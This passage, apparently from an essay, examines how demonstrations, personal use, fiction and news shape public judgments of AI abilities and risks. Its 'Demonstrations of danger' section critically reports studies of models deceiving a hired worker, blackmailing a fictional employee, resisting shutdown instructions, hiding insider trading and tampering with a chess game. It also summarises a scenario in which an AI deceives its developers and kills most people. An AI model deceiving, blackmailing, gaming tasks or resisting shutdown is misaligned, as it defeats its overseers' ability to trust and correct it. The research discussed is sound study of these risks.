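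These cases don't prove that disclosure is useless, because they are themselves a selected sample. Journalists rarely write about videos whose captions viewers read and understood. In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign people to watch the same video with or without the disclosure, then ask them how often they would expect the system to succeed on a task of their own. They should ask again a few weeks later, when viewers might remember the demonstration but forget the caption.

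The content of a disclosure also matters. "Sequences shortened throughout" would lead a viewer to expect a slower model, but not one that was looking at still pictures. For a selected demonstration, a useful disclosure gives the number of attempts. "One success in 20 takes" gives the viewer a rough success rate of 5%, while "some takes omitted" is compatible with almost any rate. Even a good disclosure works only if it accompanies the clip or the number, and Astra's headline score reached many readers without a disclosure.

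### Demonstrations of danger

Some of the best-known evidence that AI models can misbehave also comes from staged situations. Researchers give a model a goal and a fictional setting in which deceiving someone or breaking a rule would help it reach that goal. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models, criticised this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They focused on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want.

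"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But her teachers had written down the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing him without realising it. Researchers need a count of every sign, including the meaningless ones, to judge the impressive ones, just as viewers of a robot video need a count of every take to judge how reliably the robot performs.

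Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in evidence about AI. In a famous example from OpenAI's safety report, GPT-4 hired a worker online to get past a test designed to keep out bots, and deceived the worker about why it needed help. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser, which the model couldn't do itself. In another study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that they had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

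Many studies also lacked a control condition. If researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working, the result looks like resistance to human control. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but give it information that another is better. If its recommendations are just as inconsistent, the shutdown result may show only the effect of contradictory instructions.

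The usual defence of selected demonstrations is that one case is enough to show that something can happen. In one study, a model traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The researchers called this single example an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since one genuine counterexample refutes the claim that models never deceive the people they work for, however many attempts it took to find. A contrived setting is not always a flaw either. Engineers crash cars into walls under conditions that few drivers will meet, to learn what happens at the extremes.

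Rare misbehaviour can also matter a lot. A fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions would appear about 100 times a day in a system that handles a million sessions daily. But showing that a fault can occur doesn't establish how often it occurs, and applying a rate measured in a test to ordinary sessions requires some reason to think that they resemble the test. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a model can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to do it unprompted. A scenario that leaves the model only one way to succeed is much better evidence of capability than of propensity.

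Some studies report frequencies. In one, OpenAI's o3 tried to tamper with the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that "often" is a fair description of o3's behavior, but they object that the study's definition of hacking also covered merely unexpected moves, which might just be bad chess. They were judging work published by mid-2025, and they don't think scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want researchers to publish the number of attempts and the circumstances alongside any striking example.

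Companies that want to show that a model is safe should give the public the same numbers. A model that complies with one in ten dangerous requests would still have a 35% chance of refusing ten in a row, and a video of those refusals would look reassuring.

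## What using AI tools teaches about their abilities and risks

People who use an AI tool for their own work get better evidence about it than a selected demonstration provides, because they choose the tasks and see the failures as well as the successes. If a bookkeeper gives a model 20 of her invoices and it handles 14 correctly, she can estimate its success rate on her invoices at 70%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Even this rough estimate is much more informative than a video of the model handling one invoice perfectly.

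Few people keep a tally, though, and hers covers only invoices. If she wants to know whether the model can also draft a tax appeal, she has to guess from what she has seen.

### From one task to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied guesses of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* People recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey produced 18,972 such judgments.

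For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their beliefs. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to pick out pairs that would change people's minds, and later used it to predict how people would react to pairs they had never seen. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Learning more from errors can be reasonable, because someone who expects a model to be right is more surprised when it is wrong, and a surprising observation justifies a larger revision.

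People made these mistakes because they assumed that a model's abilities go together the way a person's do. After seeing Llama-2, a model from Meta, work out an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one puzzle about a football team but failed at another with almost the same wording.

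A more capable model can be worse in use if people overestimate what it can do. Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions, while model B can answer arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions but not single-variable calculus ones. A user who recognizes A's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She then sees B solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. B gets a third of them wrong, though it can do everything that A can.

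To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's predicted expectations. Each answer earned

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's confidence that it would be right, and α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to doubt a right one. A given α corresponds to someone who uses the model only when her confidence reaches α ÷ (1 + α). They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. For a user who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who needs 99%, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues concluded that large models can induce false confidence where mistakes are costly.

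The reversal is small, and some of it could be chance because each score rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The misplaced confidence is a firmer finding. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means people would have been roughly 60% confident in answers that turned out to be wrong. Their confidence would have been about the same with every model tested. But these are predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, and regular users see many.

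More experience with AI doesn't seem to improve people's judgments of its abilities much. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux gave people mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success had nothing to do with how hard humans found them. Even after many observations of its performance, participants still expected it to do well on problems that people find easy and badly on hard ones. Raux explained in MIT IDE's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people therefore overreact both to successes on hard tasks and to mistakes on easy ones. For example, a model may seem brilliant after proving a theorem or useless after miscounting the letters in a word, but neither result is a good guide to how it will handle an invoice. People made this error less often when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as less like a person.

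People also expect AI to choose as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much to share, and then predict what the model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. They describe a person's prediction as

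prediction = average human choice + ρ × (her own choice − average human choice) + r × (the AI's choice − average human choice)

A person who understood the AI would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose people on average would put $50 of $100 into a risky investment, a user would put in $80, and the AI would put in $30. If the user has ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.2, she will expect the AI to invest 50 + 0.3 × (80 − 50) + 0.2 × (30 − 50) = $55. She might then let it invest for her, though she would have refused had she known it would invest only $30. He et al. found no evidence that experienced users predicted the model's choices more accurately than inexperienced ones.

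Experience may teach so little because the model's strengths and weaknesses follow no pattern users can see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in the wording or format of a request can turn a success into a failure, and that users don't know at first where the weak spots are. The bookkeeper would learn more about how the model will handle her next invoice from 20 invoices than from 20 assorted questions, but she might still be unprepared for one in an unusual format.

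### Feeling faster

Even on tasks she knows well, a user may misjudge how much an AI tool helps, because she never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. METR tested this in a randomised trial of 16 software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their large public projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most of them used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

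| Estimate | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80.

They could have discovered this from their own notes. The study's measurements were the times that the developers recorded for each task, and these averaged 34% longer with AI than without it. Becker and colleagues reduced this to 19% because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the times they later recorded, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They misjudged only the difference that AI made, even after many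 hours with the tools.

Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though the trial couldn't establish this.

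The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects thoroughly, and the projects were old and very large, with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI would slow down people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without it.

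Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her four of 20 hours, or 20%. If she withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is two of 16 hours, or 12.5%.

METR called its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster developers had become. The follow-up shows that the 2025 trial no longer describes current tools, but it doesn't overturn the finding that developers misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain was only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important.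 METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more careful. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The survey can't show how much people exaggerate, since nobody measured the respondents' work. Almost no one METR emailed answered it, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

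Some of the problems AI causes affect people other than the user, so even an accurate log of the user's own time would miss them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individuals' gains had lasted, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than the gains. A developer who finishes her work early may not know how long a colleague spent checking it.

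### Failures too rare to meet

Personal use is weakest as evidence about rare failures. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses, the chance that someone sees no serious error in 200 uses is

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

If an AI tool made a serious error about once in every 1,000 uses, and a million people each used it 200 times, about 819,000 of them could truthfully report that they had never seen one. The other 181,000 would have seen about 200,000 serious errors between them.

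A clean record does limit how bad the system can be. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, which is approximately

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Uses without a failure | Chance of such a record if 1 use in 1,000 fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
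|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | About 1 in 7 |
| 200 | 82% | About 1 in 67 |
| 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 5% | About 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who uses a chatbot once a day would need more than eight years without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. By then its makers would have replaced the model many times, and experience with the old versions might not apply to the new one.

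The rule also assumes that she would notice every failure. If she notices only half of them, her 200 clean uses are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, not 1.5%. Errors in a chatbot's medical or legal advice may be especially hard for a layperson to notice. Her uses should also be varied, since she can learn very little from 200 recipe requests about how the system handles questions about drug doses.

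Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose she thinks a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is as likely as 1 in 10,000. After 200 uses without a failure, the chance that the system is the less reliable one falls only from 50% to 46%. Her confidence will probably rise by much more than that, because 200 good results feel like a lot.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared decisions from description, where people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with decisions from experience, where they have only their own past encounters to go on. Deciding whether to back up a hard drive is usually a decision from experience. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are, but those who learned from experience chose as if rare events were less likely than they are. This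 was partly because they relied on small samples and partly because they gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently, a recency effect.

The reversal can happen quickly. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 for certain and taking a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. At first most preferred the sure loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback most preferred the gamble. By then, they had usually found that the gamble led to no loss, either by taking it or by seeing its outcome after declining it.

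Other researchers objected that this might not be a psychological bias. In a small sample, a rare event usually turns up less often than its true rate, and often not at all, so people could be reacting sensibly to what they saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond this sampling error. The distinction matters less for a chatbot user than for a theory of choice, because she will be less careful than she should be whether she drew the wrong conclusion from her 200 uses or saw no failures in them.

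This also means people can make opposite errors about the same system. Someone who has never used a chatbot may worry too much after reading that one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, while a daily user who has never noticed such an answer may worry too little.

### When people last looked

An impression of AI tools can persist after newer models have made it outdated. The original METR trial accurately described a slowdown among experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* states that newer models make developers materially faster. A developer who read about the first trial in July 2025 and gave up AI because of it would have been avoiding a slowdown that had probably disappeared within a year.

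Published accounts can also go out of date. *Vibe Coding*, which appeared in August 2026, says the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but the estimate had changed from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR reported this as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown.

Bad impressions also last longer than good ones, because people who dislike a tool stop using it. Suppose 100 people try an AI tool that succeeds at 60% of their tasks, and everyone whose first task fails gives up. About 40 people leave believing that it never works, while the other 60 carry on and learn its true success rate. If each person's estimate is the success rate she has seen, the average estimate is 36%. A year later, a new version succeeds at 90% of tasks. The 60 remaining users learn this, but the 40 who left don't, so the average estimate rises only to 54%.

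There is some evidence for the mechanism, though real people don't all give up after one failure. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The paper also argues that workers can't entirely correct their misjudgments of AI through repeated use, because its true ability is hard to learn from feedback.

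Two people who used the same chatbot in the same week may have used different models, since companies often reserve their strongest models for paying customers. So when someone reports that AI can't do a task, or that it never makes mistakes, it helps to ask which model they used, when, and with what settings.

### Use and worry

People who use AI tend to worry about it less. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, matching the sample to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Respondents rated their worry about eight possible outcomes on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.45. Those who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower after adjustment for trust in science, sex, education and other characteristics. Women scored 0.27 points higher than men, a difference of about the same size. Users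 and non-users differed more in their support for further AI development, by 0.86 points.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found a similar pattern. Most non-users had negative opinions of both generative AI's abilities and its effects on the world, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. Users were much more likely to report a good experience with it. Non-users had rarely had any experience with it, so they must have formed their opinions in some other way, perhaps from the news, films or a general dislike of new technology.

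Neither survey shows that using AI makes people less worried. People who think chatbots are dangerous are less likely to try one, and people who try one and dislike it are likely to stop, so the remaining users would be less worried than average even if using AI changed nobody's opinion. Palm and colleagues adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, but they questioned each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether the use or the opinion came first.

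Personal use also teaches almost nothing about many of the outcomes they asked about, such as faked photographs that influence an election, over-policing caused by predictive software, and robots becoming conscious. A person who has written 50 letters with ChatGPT knows more than a non-user about how well it writes letters, but she has learned almost nothing about whether faked photographs will influence an election. If the good letters make her less worried about that, she is probably judging by how she feels about AI, as the affect heuristic predicts.

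*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) comes close to an experiment by comparing students who had AI assistance in two courses with a control group. Both groups answered questions about the risks of AI before and after. Worry about inaccurate answers fell more among the students with AI assistance, but their willingness to use AI in education hardly changed. The worry fell both among students who used the AI proactively and critically and among those who engaged with it only a little. This suggests that students could become more confident in the answers without checking them carefully, so the drop in worry isn't good evidence that the answers were accurate.

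Warnings during use can have the opposite effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested prompts that alerted people to possible risks while they were talking to a chatbot. Participants afterwards judged its answers less consistently correct, but their overall trust in AI stayed largely the same. The warnings may also have made answers without one look more trustworthy than they were. People seem able to learn that a particular answer is doubtful without changing their general opinion of AI.

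Researchers could learn more by recruiting people who have never used a chatbot and randomly assigning half to use one for a month on tasks of their own. They would record how often it succeeded, then ask both groups about harms a user might encounter, such as wrong answers, and harms a user almost certainly wouldn't, such as cyberattacks. If drafting letters for a month made people less afraid of cyberattacks, that experience would hardly justify the change.

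## Science fiction and imagined futures

Someone who has never used a chatbot can still picture a computer taking control of a country's missiles, because she has seen it happen in films. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1973 that people judge how likely a unique event is by how easily they can think of a story leading to it, and they later called this the simulation heuristic. People also use it to judge how close something came to happening.

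In Tversky and Kahneman's standard example, two men get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. The first man's flight left on time. The second man's flight left late, and he missed it by five minutes. Most people thought the second man would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights. It is easier to imagine a drive that takes five minutes less than one that takes thirty minutes less.

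### Picturing an election result

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record.

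Earlier researchers had found that people who explain why an event might happen come to think it more likely, perhaps because explaining it brings possible causes to mind. Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no further difference. He concluded that being able to picture the event was enough to make it seem more likely.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews the studies that followed and proposes another reason. To imagine or explain something, people have to treat it as true for a while, and meanwhile they look for evidence that fits it and neglect the alternatives. If that is right, a novel about a rogue AI could affect readers even if they find the events hard to picture, because they have to accept while reading that the AI has gone rogue.

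In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that imagining a disease's symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if they were hard to picture. Asking people to imagine an unfamiliar AI danger could therefore backfire, because they might take their failure to picture it as a sign that it won't happen.

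Imagining an event repeatedly seems to make it more plausible mainly when the event is emotional. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine 90 encounters, each combining a person, a place and an object from the student's own life. The students imagined half of the encounters once on the day of the test and half four times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

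| Kind of encounter | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral encounters was small enough to be chance. Emotional encounters were at first rated less plausible than neutral ones, and repetition closed the gap. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and especially emotional arousal, with correlations of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.59. These correlations come from only 30 people and don't show which of the three, if any, caused the rise in plausibility.

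Imagining an outcome does not always make it seem more likely. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, had 187 students list personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve them. Some then spent several minutes vividly imagining success, while a control group searched for rotated letters. Immediately afterwards, the groups' ratings didn't differ. Ten minutes later, the students who had imagined success thought it less likely than the control group did, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and they also found it harder to picture vividly. A few minutes of imagining may add little when people have already thought a good deal about their goals, as they usually have, but most people have thought much less about what an advanced AI system might do.

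Imagining can also change what people remember of their earlier answers. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007), in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, asked students to imagine replacing their caffeinated soft drinks with something else. Their reported consumption fell from 9.0 drinks a week to 4.9, and they recalled their original answer as 6.2 on average. In a second experiment, students who only read information relevant to themselves also reported drinking less, but they remembered their original answer accurately. If the same happens with forecasts, someone whose estimate of AI risk has doubled since she saw a film may believe it has risen by much less.

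### Why detail makes a story less probable

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) ≤ P(A)

A blackout caused by AI next year is at least as likely as one caused next year by hackers using a stolen AI model against the Texas grid in a heatwave. But the longer description is easier to picture and could easily seem more likely.

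The Decision Lab's *Decision Biases Among Lawyers* describes one of Tversky and Kahneman's pairs of scenarios. Some participants estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and they gave higher estimates, although every flood in California is also a flood in North America. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The earthquake scenario gives a cause and a specific place, which the more general scenario lacks.

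One objection is that people may read the shorter description as excluding the longer one, so that "flood" means a flood without an earthquake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, answers it in *Conjunction Fallacy* by citing a similar experiment in which each group saw only one description and so had no reason to read it as excluding the other. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions.

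People may also judge a story by how typical it seems, and a typical detail can make up for an odd one. An essay on Read the Sequences describes this as averaging the details, when their probabilities should be multiplied. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). A reader who averages the steps will feel about 80% sure of it.

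Giving a probability for each pathway to an outcome can reverse the effect. In a series of experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning these probabilities, apparently because each one is lower than the probability of the outcome itself and pulled their estimate down. If six mutually exclusive pathways to an AI catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the total would be 30%, but someone who had just read six small numbers might say 10%.

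### What films might do to judgments of AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, so they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this good-story bias. Hardly any film shows humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, since it would have little plot, but audiences are familiar with films in which a few brave people fight back against machines. The bias can therefore lead people to fear a robot war too much and neglect a disaster that gives no one a chance to fight.

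In a 2007 essay on what he called generalizing from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky made the related complaint that people who discuss AI by way of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* treat the films as historical cases. A screenwriter chooses one thing to happen next, for dramatic effect, while a forecaster has to spread probability over everything that could happen. Such a film has a likelihood ratio of about one, because the studio would have made it whether or not advanced AI was going to be dangerous.

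Fiction can still show a viewer a possibility she hadn't considered, or contain an argument she can check. She should then change her mind because of the argument, which would be just as good a reason if she had read it in a dull memo.

Films could also lead people to dismiss serious warnings. Someone who hears that a future AI system might resist being shut down may picture a red-eyed metal skeleton and stop listening. The debate over autonomous weapons includes complaints that fiction makes people too fearful and that it makes them too dismissive. An essay from the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. But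 a warning's resemblance to a film is not evidence against it, unless the person giving it got the idea from the film and has no other support for it.

### What researchers have found

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the claim about killer robots in an experiment they published in 2018 and described on the politics site Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, varying whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen, asking half the sample before the weapons questions and the other half after. If films shape opinion by coming to mind, people who had just been reminded of them should have opposed the weapons more.

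Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the reminder did affect this group. In an earlier analysis, Carpenter had found that calling the effort the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" didn't change support for it.

The difference between heavy and light viewers is a correlation. People who like films about robots may differ from others in many ways, some of which may affect their opinion of weapons. The reminder was part of the experiment, so its effect on heavy viewers is better evidence that films can influence opinion. The effect also fits the availability heuristic, since a reminder can bring to mind only films that a person has seen. But it appeared only in a subgroup, where chance findings are common.

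A few words in a survey are also a weak test of how decades of films have affected people's views. Nearly all the participants had presumably known about killer robots for years, and no experiment can now recruit Americans who grew up without such films. Few people mentioned science fiction when Young and Carpenter asked them to explain their views in their own words, though people don't always know where their fears come from.

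Reading or watching a story may have more effect than hearing a phrase from one. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction increased support for radical and violent political action. The experiments measured what people thought was justified, not what they thought was likely.

Other research describes the stories and the public's opinions without testing whether one causes the other. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted their ideas about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. They paired the hope of a life without work with the fear of becoming obsolete, for example, and the hope of power over others with the fear of an uprising. In a related survey of about 1,000 British adults, only two of these eight hopes and fears, an easier life and a longer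 one, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. They could have got that idea from films or from newspapers, which often illustrate AI articles with pictures of robots.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a nationally representative panel for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. People already interested in AI might follow the news and have more to say on both sides, so the survey can't show that the news gave them either idea.

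### *AI 2027* as a deliberate story

Some forecasters deliberately write their forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells the near future of AI almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research, and China steals one of them. When staff find signs that a newer model is deceiving them, the company has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending it races on and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and people survive, but a small group holds enormous power.

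Such a story can correct neglect by giving readers who could not imagine how software might endanger anyone one account of how it could. A detailed scenario is also easier to criticise than a general warning. A reader can question whether the theft would happen or whether research would speed up so quickly, and the writers can reply.

AI 2027 is so detailed that the whole story is much less probable than most of its parts. Its two endings help only a little, because both depend on everything before the split. If that shared part has a 20% chance of happening, the two endings together can't have more than a 20% chance. Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, had a median for general AI later than 2027 when it appeared, so he thought the title's date was more likely than not too early. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invited readers to write competing scenarios and offered prizes, which was sensible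 because one good story tends to make people overlook other possibilities.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If 2027 ends without a company like OpenBrain, some will conclude that the danger was imaginary, although the failure of one scenario is only weak evidence against the others.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, March 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event was mostly argument, without a scenario like *AI 2027*, though the book's title alone gives people something to picture.

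The survey asked how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

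| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Bayes' rule would predict this pattern if the arguments were good, because people who had already heard them had less to learn. The same pattern would be expected if newcomers were more easily swayed by an eloquent speaker. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot for about an hour on a subject they barely knew.

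The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its median answer before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask people to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject or a speaker who argued the opposite case. Some attendees may have raised their answers because they sensed what the hosts wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the unpersuaded were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the reported average rise is too large. The study did not follow people up, so the rise may have faded within weeks, as Tversky and Kahneman thought the effect of a film about nuclear war would.

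Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Anyone attending a talk on why AI will kill everyone could have guessed that direction, so a coherent forecaster would have included much of the rise in their estimate before the talk began.

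## News coverage, repetition and the spread of alarm or enthusiasm

Unlike the audience at the Harvard talk, most people learn about AI at second or third hand, from a reporter, a politician or a friend who sends a link, each of whom decides what to pass on. The stories they repeat most often become the easiest to recall. Two well-known models describe how this happens, and both can be checked against the alarm over AI in the summer and autumn of 2026, which pollsters followed closely.

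### Stations that strengthen or weaken a warning

Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern and expense. Their model, in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, uses terms from radio. An accident or a scientific report sends out a signal, and "stations" receive it and pass it on. The stations include scientists, government agencies, newsrooms, campaign groups and circles of friends.

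A station, such as a newsroom, changes the signal in several steps. A newsroom that receives a 60-page accident report keeps a few of its facts. An editor interprets them partly through the availability heuristic, by recalling similar cases. She decides who is to blame, looks at how rival papers are treating the story, and gives it the front page or drops it. Her readers go through the same steps with the facts she has kept. According to Kasperson and colleagues, a signal tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when people dispute it, when it is presented dramatically and when the words carry strong associations.

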